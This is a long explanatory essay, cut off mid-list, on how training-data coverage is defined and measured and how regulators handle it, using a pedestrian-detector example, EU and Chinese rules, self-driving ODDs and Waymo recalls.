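# Can training data coverage be meaningfully specified for open-ended AI systems?

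## What does it mean to say that training data cover a system's situations?

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples. To build software that finds pedestrians in camera images, an engineer collects images, marks the pedestrians in them, and runs a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its output agrees with the marks. The marked images are the training data. Where they leave something out, the model has to extrapolate, so people who assess such systems for safety often ask that the data "cover" the situations the system will meet. In a typical example from Confiance.ai, a French industrial research programme, Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* that verification requires at least that training and testing data cover all *relevant* operational conditions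 (their italics).

Nobody can check that requirement as it stands. Two people could look at the same dataset, one could report full coverage and the other 42%, and both could have counted correctly. To get the same answer they would have to agree on four things:

1. The reference set, which is the list or space of situations against which they count.
2. How the reference set divides into cells. A cell is one combination of attribute values, such as "night, snow, under 20 metres".
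3. How much data a cell needs before it counts.
4. Who decides which situations are relevant, and therefore which cells belong in the count at all.

Coverage is then the share of cells that hold at least the required amount of data.

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) defines coverage by counting, for data described by categories. If a dataset has d attributes, and attribute k can take c_k values, there are c_1 × c_2 × … × c_d full combinations of values. The user sets a threshold τ, and a combination counts as covered if at least τ items in the dataset match it. A continuous quantity such as distance must first be divided into a few ranges.

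The threshold matters more here than in ordinary software testing. A conventional bug is usually deterministic, so a test suite needs the triggering combination of inputs only once, whereas a model learns through repetition. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), at Virginia Tech and the US standards institute NIST, point out that a single occurrence of a combination may not be enough to influence the model, and that simply recording which combinations are present or absent misses this. It is harder to say how many occurrences would be enough. Asudeh and colleagues borrow a rule of thumb from survey research, 20 to 50 people per minor subgroup, and report that their experiments fitted it. Those experiments used criminal-justice records, which are short rows of categories, and there is no particular reason to expect that 30 images would be enough to teach a neural network to detect a pedestrian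 in falling snow.

The fourth item requires human judgement because no formula supplies it. Asudeh and colleagues keep a human expert in the process to choose the attributes, remove unrealistic combinations (their example is a teenager with a graduate degree) and say which gaps are worth filling. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reached a similar view for aircraft. Its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* describes assessing completeness as case-by-case work that mostly needs "extensive expert work and expert judgement".

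### A pedestrian detector with 36 cells

Suppose the makers of a pedestrian detector describe each training image by three attributes: light (day, dusk, night), weather (clear, rain, fog, snow) and distance to the pedestrian (under 20 m, 20–50 m, over 50 m). That gives 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 cells. An invented dataset of 10,000 images might fall into them like this:

| Light and weather | Under 20 m | 20–50 m | Over 50 m |
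|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear | 2,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Day, rain | 600 | 700 | 400 |
| Day, fog | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Day, snow | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Dusk, clear | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Night, clear | 400 | 290 | 10 |
| Dusk or night with rain, fog or snow (six combinations) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 30 images, the dataset covers all ten attribute values when each is counted separately. Even the rarest, fog and snow, have 300 images each. But it covers only 15 of the 36 full combinations, or 42%. For example, it has images of night and images of snow, but none of a snowy night.

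*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) defines "t-way" coverage as the number of combinations of t attribute values that appear in the data, divided by the number of valid combinations of that size. With t = 2 and the same threshold of 30, the pedestrian data cover 24 of 33 pairs, or 73%. The same dataset's coverage is therefore 100%, 73% or 42%, depending on t.

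The choice of cells changes the coverage figure just as easily. Merging dusk with night, and rain with fog and snow, leaves 12 cells, of which 9 pass, so coverage rises from 42% to 75% without any new images. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, which draws on work on aircraft collision avoidance at the German Aerospace Center, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write that divisions that are too coarse can hide safety-critical gaps, while very fine ones multiply the combinations until the analysis becomes demanding. They also measure coverage over full combinations of parameters, because checking one parameter at a time misses gaps where parameters interact.

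The makers can also reach 100% coverage by shrinking the reference set. If they declare that the detector works only by day, in clear weather or rain, six cells remain and all six pass. Engineers usually do this for driving systems by stating an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system should work. The restriction is legitimate if the car switches the detector off at dusk. If the detector keeps running at night, the 100% is meaningless because it leaves out conditions in which the detector is used.

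### Completeness, representativeness and performance

Coverage is easy to confuse with three other properties. A dataset has completeness if no relevant part of the reference set lacks data. It has representativeness if its proportions match those the system meets in use. Adequate performance belongs to the system and means that it does its job well enough. Any one of the four can hold while the rest fail:

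- High coverage alone. The makers collect 1,000 images for each of 35 cells and none for the last, a foggy night with a pedestrian under 20 m away. Coverage is 97%. The missing cell is a dangerous one, the equal counts resemble no real road, and if the annotators marked the pedestrians carelessly the detector will work badly everywhere.
- Completeness alone. Every cell holds exactly one image. Nothing is missing, yet at a threshold of 30 coverage is zero, the proportions are wrong, and 36 images will not train a usable detector.
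- Representativeness alone. The makers draw 1,000 random frames from cars in a region where a snowy night turns up once in 5,000 frames. The proportions are right to within chance. The sample most likely contains no snowy night, many other cells fall short of 30, and the detector may well fail in them.
- Performance alone. The makers train only on clear days, three cells out of 36, but start from a model that has already learned to recognise people from millions of other photographs. It may do well at dusk and in rain all the same.

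Cody and colleagues found that coverage and performance can be only loosely related. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones, describing every image by four simple attributes. They called a test image "not covered" if any pair of its attribute values was absent from the training data. At a rotation of 15 degrees, the network read 96% of the covered images correctly and 81% of the uncovered ones. At 90 degrees, it read only 21% of the covered images correctly and 9% of the uncovered ones. The choice of attributes also mattered, because the correlation between coverage and error disappeared when the researchers left out the one attribute that was sensitive to rotation.

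Representativeness and coverage are in tension. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, compare coverage to Noah's Ark, which has some of everything aboard, and contrast it with a sample that is a miniature of the population. A dataset that strictly follows the Noah's Ark principle will usually get the population's proportions wrong. If all 36 cells are filled equally, for example, snow becomes as common as clear sky. A faithful miniature has few examples in the rare cells, which is why Asudeh and colleagues argue that representative training data are not enough if a system must also handle less common categories well.

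Proportions matter most when someone wants a single figure for accuracy. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. At Germany's actual ratio of roughly four cats to three dogs, the figure is 90.7%. Both testers covered both animals amply, but neither measured the accuracy at the actual ratio. Weighting the results by that ratio corrects the figure, but only if the ratio is known. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that if the distribution of the population is unknown, nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents it.

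Matching each attribute separately does not guarantee coverage either, as Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard note. In the pedestrian data, 7% of images show night and 3% show snow. Even if those shares exactly matched the road in question, the data would still contain no images of a snowy night.

Writers do not use these terms consistently. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021 and found the coverage idea of a good sample in 61% and the miniature idea in 14%. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) finds that people use "representative data" in both senses. In aviation, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats completeness and representativeness as the two parts of coverage, and adds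 that existing guidance does not specify how to quantify either.

### Training data and test data

Developers normally fit a model on a training set, tune its settings on a validation set, and measure its performance on a test set that it has not seen. A statement about coverage can refer to any of these sets, and in many standards and papers it refers to the test set. EASA wants all three sets to be complete and representative, but its final data check is specifically whether the test data cover the whole ODD. The collision-avoidance method that uses full combinations of parameters also measures coverage by test data, since a cell passes when one simulated encounter has run inside it.

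Training coverage is the range of situations in which the model had examples to learn from, and test coverage is the range in which someone has checked what the model does. A gap in training data may be harmless, as the slightly rotated digits show, but an assessor needs test data to find that out.

A data collection can include every required type of case even when the training data within it do not. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for SMIRK, a demonstrator emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians in a simulated environment. Its data requirements are unusually concrete. The data must show all types of pedestrian that occur in the design domain, at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, and at paces from standing still to running at 15 km/h. The team generated 4,928 scenarios, 616 for each of eight pedestrian figures, and made sure that no figure in the test data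 had appeared in development. As a result, the development data contain only three figures, two men and a woman. The child and the construction worker appear only in the verification data, so the team never trained the detector on a child, although the collection as a whole includes every pedestrian type.

That was deliberate, and it makes the test harder. It also means that the claim "the data include all types of pedestrian" holds for the whole collection but not for the training set. Cody and colleagues measure this gap as the share of combinations in the test data that are absent from the training data.

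### What engineers report

These definitions are simple to write down, but practitioners report difficulty specifying training data. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work on safety-critical machine learning, recruited from academia and from five companies, mostly in the automotive and telecommunications sectors. They identified 17 challenges in six groups. Three of those groups concern training data: missing guidelines for selecting it, unclear design domains, and safety standards that do not fit.

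Six interviewees described missing requirements for data variety and missing criteria for completeness. One had been told to collect data under varying weather conditions and asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should be in darkness, how much in rain and how much in snow. Those are questions about cells and thresholds. Three interviewees traced the difficulty back to an unclear design domain, meaning that nobody had fixed the reference set. One theme under that heading is that the design domain depends on the available data. But a team that draws up its list of situations from the data it already holds will always find that the data cover the list.

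Ten interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and the companies' own contacts proposed whom to interview. But *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a later study of the instructions for labelling autonomous-driving data, also reports ambiguity, difficult edge cases and changing requirements. All of these engineers were working on systems with a bounded job.

### Language models and agents

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a corpus that can contain trillions of words from web pages, books and program code. Developers filter the corpus for quality and adjust the mix of sources, but they do not choose texts to cover a list of situations.

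In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it further on written examples of good answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and tasks where a program can check the result. Much of the data at this stage is the model's own attempts at tasks, so there is no single fixed dataset in which to count cells.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. The user sets a goal, and the model issues a command, such as to search the web, edit a file or send a message. The surrounding software runs the command and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next command. This can go on for hours.

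Such systems are open-ended, meaning nobody lists their possible tasks and inputs in advance. They accept free-form input, and users bring tasks the developers never considered. Agents also take long sequences of actions. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible paths, compared with the pedestrian detector's 36 cells.

Free-form input is the least of these difficulties. A camera image can also show almost anything, and EASA concedes that it is impossible to codify every background. But the pedestrian detector has only one task, so its makers can identify what makes a person hard to see: light, weather and distance. For an open-ended system, the attributes that matter change with the request. The choice of language matters a great deal for a translation but hardly at all for a sum, and whether a database is live or a copy matters only when an agent is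 about to delete something from it.

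## What do laws and standards now require?

The European Union's AI Act bases its data rules for AI systems on what each system is for. Article 10 sets data requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI safety components in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. General-purpose language models come under a separate chapter with different duties.

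### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which includes amendments made in July 2026, requires training, validation and testing data to be:

- relevant
- "sufficiently representative"
- free of errors, "to the best extent possible"
- complete, with the same qualification.

Paragraph 3 ends its list of these criteria with the words "in view of the intended purpose". Paragraph 4 also requires the data to reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, but only "to the extent required by the intended purpose". Paragraph 2, on how developers manage data, has a similar condition. An inspector therefore cannot apply any of the four criteria to a dataset without knowing the system's purpose.

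The provider, usually the company that develops and markets the system, states that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. For a tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs in Portugal, this statement is a good start on a reference set because it suggests which qualifications, employers and kinds of applicant the tool will have to handle. But Article 10 does not specify how finely to divide them or how many past applications each cell needs, and it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently".

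The Act also requires providers to identify "relevant data gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance", which is its nearest equivalent to a requirement to list empty cells. Another provision allows a combination of datasets to meet the criteria when no single dataset does. This presumably lets a developer pool several incomplete training sets, but the wording does not clearly rule out using test data to make up for a gap in training data. Under that looser reading, the SMIRK braking demonstrator might count as complete, even though its developers kept the child pedestrian for verification only.

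No provider has to comply with Article 10 yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The deadline for the listed uses had been 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A system for one of these uses that is on the market before the new date will come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified. Orrick attributes the delay partly to problems with technical standards.

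### The draft standard for datasets

Those standards could replace much of the argument about what "sufficiently representative" means. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission reviews each finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. A company that follows a cited standard then gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start by assuming the company meets the corresponding legal requirement.

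The standard on data is prEN 18284 ("prEN" marks a draft). Work on it began in September 2024, according to *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the project page of DIN, the German standards body. The standard's scope includes metrics and a methodology for assessing the representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness of training, validation and test data for any AI technology.

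In February 2026 the drafters were still revising the text. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that they aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June. A public enquiry would follow, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies responsible, decided that a successful enquiry would be enough for publication, without the usual final vote. They will deal with comments in the next edition. But an enquiry can fail, as one on a companion standard for quality management did when it closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, nevertheless now lists that standard as published.

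Davenport, who convenes the working group writing the draft, outlined its June 2025 version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (2025). The draft had chapters on governance, raw data, annotations, release, maintenance and the use of datasets. None of the chapter titles mentions coverage, though a chapter could address it without naming it in the title.

A finished standard with a metric for completeness would specify how to measure it, and perhaps how much is enough. But a standard meant for any AI technology cannot also list the situations that a recruitment tool or an insulin pump will encounter. Metrics can still be useful without such a list. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that ETSI, another European standards body, has published 18 metrics for data quality, and that tests on real datasets exposed privacy risks and gender bias. People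 can often find such faults by examining the dataset itself, but to find a missing situation, they have to know which situation to look for.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a non-binding guide to Article 10 for use until the standards are available. It advises providers to choose their own quality dimensions, define a check for each, and set a pass mark. In its example of a system that recommends employees for promotion, completeness means that every employee's record contains a joining date and a current status. AESIA recommends requiring 100% completeness for essential fields. A company could meet that requirement with complete records of 500 engineers and none of its cleaners, because the check detects empty fields in a record but not empty cells in a reference set. AESIA lists representativeness as a separate dimension, but the provider again chooses whether and how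 to measure it.

### What providers of general-purpose models owe instead

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models must still publish the summary, but they are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the AI Act calls systemic risk.

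The Commission settled the form of that summary in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It extends to every stage from pre-training to post-training, and providers must report, among other things:

- the amount of each type of data, within one of three ranges. For text these are under 1 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion
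- the kinds of content and the languages
- the names of large public datasets
- the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies
- whether they trained on users' data or on the output of other AI models.

The European Commission's template for summarizing training data has no field for coverage. Providers report where the data came from, but readers cannot tell from this which situations the data contain. For example, a reader who sees the name of a large web forum cannot tell whether the corpus includes thirty conversations in Polish about a drug overdose. The size ranges are little help, since the upper limit of the middle range is 10,000 times its lower limit. The Commission does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources, in order to protect trade secrets.

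The entry for languages comes closest to specifying coverage. Providers describe which languages the data include, with particular attention to the EU's official ones. Those 24 languages are in effect a reference set, but there is no threshold, so a provider with very little Maltese could still truthfully list it. The Commission designed the summary mainly to help people, including copyright holders, enforce their rights. It also hopes that companies building on a model can use the summary to assess the diversity of the data, but that seems hard to do without knowing the proportions.

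*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. That count may have risen since, because enforcement began on 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The paper also introduces 242 metrics for judging whether a summary is clear, complete, consistent, correct and usable, but even a perfect score would not show whether the data suit a particular use.

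### China's numbers for generative AI

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets numerical requirements for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but it supports the filing and registration of services with the authorities, so companies have a strong reason to follow it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated the final text as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Its translators question how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

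An appendix to the standard lists 31 safety risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

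The main provisions differ in what they apply to, in whether they require something to be present or absent, and in how much force they have:

| Provision | Applies to | Requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content in any source | Training data | Absence | Main text, "shall" |
| Several sources for each language and each type of data | Training data | Presence | Main text, "shall" |
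| Safety annotation rules that span all 31 risks | Instructions for labelling training data | Presence | Main text, "should" |
| At least 90% of sampled outputs free of the 31 risks | Model outputs | Absence | Main text, "shall" |
| At least 2,000 test questions, with 50 or 20 per risk | Test data | Presence | Appendix, "for reference" |
| At least 96% of 4,000 sampled items clean | Training data | Absence | Appendix, "for reference" |

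Most of the numerical requirements for training data limit what it may contain. A provider samples each source before collecting from it and again afterwards, and discards the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. The provider then filters everything that remains. In the reference method for checking the result, assessors inspect at least 4,000 random items for each type of data, such as text or images, and expect 96% of them to be clean. They also run automated checks on at least a tenth of the data and expect 98% of it to be clean. Because these checks test only for prohibited content, a corpus on a single narrow subject could pass all of them.

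Two of the standard's provisions concern what to include, but neither specifies how much data. The first requires more than one source for each language and data type, which assessors verify by counting the sources in the provider's records. Two small Thai websites would be enough for Thai. The second covers safety annotation, in which people label examples that help train the model to respond safely. The annotators' instructions "should" cover all 31 risks, whereas the neighbouring clauses use "shall". The standard sets no minimum number of labelled examples for any risk, so a provider could write instructions about trade secrets and then label hardly any examples involving them.

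Minimum counts appear only in the reference methods, which give them for test questions and for the keyword lists that providers use to filter content. The bank of test questions should contain at least 50 for each of the 17 risks under core values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130, so the provider can distribute the remaining 870 of the 2,000 questions however it likes. The appendix containing these methods is only for reference, but the main text directs readers to it for how to measure the 90% pass rate, so its methods probably have some influence in practice.

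This is a coverage requirement in the full sense, with a list, a counting rule and a threshold, but it has three weaknesses. First, 50 questions will usually miss a fault that appears once in several hundred answers. Second, the question bank must include every language that the service supports, but the minimums apply to each risk, not to each risk in each language. The provider of a service in ten languages could use only Chinese for its 50 questions about ethnic hatred. The pedestrian data had the same problem when they included night and snow but no snowy night. Third, four of the 31 risks are catch-all categories, such as "other types of discriminatory content". They make the list formally exhaustive, but a provider can fill them with whatever questions are readily available.

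The appendix also describes two banks of at least 500 questions each for testing refusals. One contains questions that the model should refuse to answer. The other contains questions that it should answer, on subjects including Chinese history, geography, religion, gender and health, with at least 20 for each subject. A specialised model may leave out subjects unrelated to its field, but the provider must then cover them in the first bank. A provider that narrows its model's scope, as one might limit a pedestrian detector to daytime, must therefore also test whether the model refuses questions outside that scope.

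### Two guidance texts for engineers

*Sufficiency of training data*, part of the University of York's guidance for safety engineers on robots and autonomous systems, sets the objective that training data be sufficiently representative of the environment and scenarios in which the system operates. It calls for "sufficient coverage of all operating scenarios in the defined operating environment". The guidance thus treats coverage as part of representativeness, and gives no metric or threshold for either. It does expect developers to show that performance on test data is not much worse than on training data, which they can measure only for the scenarios in the test data.

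The AI assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, is more explicit about what to do when coverage cannot be measured. Developers should use a quantitative metric where possible. Otherwise, they should give a reasoned argument that the data are sufficient and log new scenarios that arise in operation.

The logging improves on York's objective, which assumes that someone has already defined the operating environment, because a log lets developers extend an incomplete definition. If a delivery robot encounters a flooded pavement for the first time, its operators can add flooding to the definition and collect data for it. This works less well for a chatbot, because nearly every conversation is new in some respect. Its operators would need a rule for deciding which differences matter, and they would need much of the reference set they lack to write it.

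### Who draws up the list?

Of these texts, only the Chinese standard supplies its own reference set. It can do so because its 31 risks are things a model should not produce, and a government can list what it prohibits. A government has no comparable list of the tasks people bring to a chatbot, so a model that passes the tests on all 31 risks may still give poor instructions for repairing a boiler.

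The European texts leave developers to list what the training data must cover. Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, the list follows from the purpose the provider states. In York's guidance, it follows from the defined operating environment. Fraunhofer's catalogue lets developers justify their list and add to it later. European aviation guidance also starts from conditions the applicant describes.

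This can work for the nursing-recruitment tool because its purpose is narrow enough for an authority to examine the provider's list and object that, say, it omits nurses who trained abroad. A general assistant is meant to help with whatever the user asks, so "complete in view of the intended purpose" has no definite meaning for it. The Act mostly avoids this problem by applying Article 10 only to systems with a high-risk use.

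The problem returns when a company builds its recruitment tool on someone else's language model. The tool has a narrow purpose, but much of its behaviour comes from a corpus that another company assembled for no particular purpose and describes publicly by dataset and domain name. Article 10(6) applies the data criteria only to test data when a system is developed without training. If that exemption covers companies that use a bought-in model unchanged, which is arguable, nobody has to show that the training data are suitable for hiring nurses.

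## How do self-driving cars make the demand concrete?

Engineers of self-driving cars have to draw up the list themselves, and they begin with the operational design domain (ODD). SAE International, an engineering society, defines the ODD in its standard J3016 as the "operating conditions under which" a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These include "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the "requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, uses almost the same wording.

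Nobody can count against a definition that general, so standards bodies have published taxonomies that break it into attributes. ASAM, an association that writes standards for simulating and testing vehicles, explains that the British specification PAS 1883 supplies a taxonomy and that the international standard ISO 34503 builds a format for ODDs on it. The taxonomy has three branches:

- Scenery: road types, lanes, junctions, signs, bridges, and temporary structures such as roadworks.
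- Environmental conditions: weather, dust and smoke, light, and radio connectivity.
- Dynamic elements: other traffic, and the vehicle itself.

Each branch divides further until it reaches something measurable, such as millimetres of rain per hour. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, compared international approaches to describing ODDs and called the resulting attributes "not set in stone, nor exhaustive".

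### From one sentence to a data requirement

Suppose a company writes this ODD for a driverless shuttle: "Town streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., in dry weather or light rain." Its engineers might turn the sentence into attributes like this:

| Words in the ODD | Attribute | Possible values | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town streets | Road layout | Two-way, one-way, junction, roundabout | Does a street under repair count? |
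| Up to 50 km/h | Speed limit | 20, 30, 50 km/h | What if other drivers speed? |
| 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. | Light | Day, dusk, lamp-lit night | Must every street have lamps? |
| Dry or light rain | Rainfall | None, up to 2.5 mm per hour | How does the shuttle measure it? |
| (nothing) | Other road users | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians, animals | Everything |

The hours include darkness, because in a northern winter the sun sets well before 10 p.m. The sentence also leaves out the people the shuttle is most likely to hurt.

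Engineers next derive scenarios from the ODD, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes. A logical scenario gives ranges for some of the parameters, and a concrete scenario picks one starting value from each range. For the shuttle, a logical scenario could be a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars, 10 to 40 metres ahead, at a walk or a run, in any permitted light and weather. In one concrete version, the pedestrian walks out 22 metres ahead at dusk, in 1.2 mm of rain per hour.

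The engineers can then specify the data they need. With two ranges of distance, two paces, three kinds of light and two levels of rainfall, the scenario has 24 cells. They might require 200 recorded or staged crossings in each cell, or 4,800 in all, plus a separate test set with different pedestrians. An outsider could check whether the data met that requirement.

But only light and rainfall came from the ODD. An engineer added distance and pace after thinking about how pedestrians behave, and another engineer might also have added whether the pedestrian is pushing a pram. The ODD does not determine the figure of 200 either.

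### The edge of the domain

A company with no data for snow can exclude snow from its car's operational design domain (ODD), but the car must still handle everything inside the ODD. A regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, describes automated driving systems as able to manage all driving situations "reasonably expected" within their ODD without further input from the driver.

If snow starts halfway through a journey, the car has to notice and then get to safety. The EU's approval rules call the move to safety a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a "stable and stopped state" called a minimal risk condition. The manufacturer must also explain to the authority how the design keeps the vehicle safe in conditions that exceed the ODD. In the United Nations work on similar rules, SAE has proposed guidance under which a vehicle that leaves its ODD must aim to stop in a safe location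 and obey traffic rules while doing so, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The location matters because a car can be stable and stopped in a live freeway lane and still be in danger.

Some exits from the ODD are easier to detect than others. A clock shows when it is 10 p.m., and a rain sensor can measure rainfall. A closed lane is harder to detect because the car has to recognise the cones and signs, and the perception system that might miss them is the same one that would have to detect the exit. The makers could train a separate network to detect unfamiliar input, but that network would need training data too. Christensen and colleagues leave such detectors out of their method because each would need its own ODD.

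### Scenarios that nobody has listed

A self-driving car can cause a crash when nothing in it has broken. The camera, the software and the brakes all work as designed, but the design does not allow for a person carrying a large mirror across the road. ISO 21448, published in 2022 under the title *Safety of the intended functionality*, deals with such cases. It sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know of them and whether the car handles them safely:

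| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers have identified the scenario, and the car copes | Engineers have identified it, and the car does not cope |
| Unknown | Nobody has thought of it, but the car would cope | Nobody has thought of it, and the car would fail |

For known unsafe scenarios, the engineers improve the system or restrict the ODD. They have to search for unknown ones through road trials, randomised simulation and reports from cars in service. Each scenario they discover becomes a known one that they can work on. The standard's aim is to shrink both unsafe groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody could show that the unknown unsafe group is empty, and the standard does not require it.

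A coverage figure is a percentage of known scenarios, so a company can truthfully report 100% however many unsafe scenarios remain unknown. Estimating how many are missing is a statistical problem, and for rare events it requires driving enormous distances.

The EU's approval rules have the same problem. They define "critical scenarios" to include unexpected conditions of exceptionally low probability. The application form has an entry for the manufacturer's selection of these scenarios, but a manufacturer can only select conditions that somebody has already imagined.

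### Closed lanes and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its cars twice in 2026 over freeway closures. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department said three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was controlling traffic. It called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety" (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

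Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Rivers (2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*) reported that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Hale (2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*) reported 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries.

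Waymo had no final fix for the closed lanes when it filed, so its cars are staying off freeways for now. In effect the ODD has shrunk, which is the remedy that ISO 21448 allows. But this happened only after the cars had encountered closed lanes on public roads, even though roadworks have their own heading in the ISO 34503 taxonomy and Waymo had known about closed ramps since June at the latest. It isn't clear whether the June remedy failed or whether a closed lane differs enough from a closed ramp to need its own remedy. The training data may also have contained plenty of closed lanes, and the fault may lie elsewhere, for example in how the software plans a route once it has detected the cones.

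A separate recall, in December 2025, shows more clearly that listing a scenario does not make it safe. Waymo cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo said it had fully deployed corrected software by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the correction had worked, and that NHTSA said most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo's deployment date. American driving schools teach every learner about stopped school buses. The scenario was known, in ISO 21448's terms, and on NHTSA's account it may well have stayed unsafe for a year.

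### Where written ODDs fall short

The shuttle's "light rain" is a typical weakness. A person understands it, but a simulator cannot generate it and a monitor cannot compare it with a sensor reading. ASAM is developing OpenODD, a format for machine-interpretable ODDs, and wants every attribute to be measurable and verifiable.

Even an ODD with precise attributes would leave out how road users behave. It can state that cyclists are present, but it will not normally mention that some ride the wrong way down a one-way street. WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, raised this point during the UN drafting. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the working papers, WMG said a sentence in the draft guidance was factually wrong because an ODD does not define traffic behaviour.

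Combinations of parameters are even harder to specify. Christensen and colleagues divide an ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters constrain each other. For instance, a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed, so some combinations of speed and turning radius cannot occur. Engineers can often list the ranges easily, but Christensen and colleagues consider many of the constraints almost impossible to define beforehand, especially those that depend on something as complex as weather. If engineers omit these constraints, the ODD will include many impossible combinations, but if they guess, they may exclude a combination that does occur.

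### Letting the data draw the boundary

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose to skip the guessing and derive the ODD from recorded operation. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the measured parameters, such as speed, rainfall and distance to the next vehicle. The method works in four steps:

1. It places a bell-shaped function on every record. The value is 1 at the record itself and falls off as exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance from the record measured in widths of the bell. The spacing of neighbouring records determines the widths.
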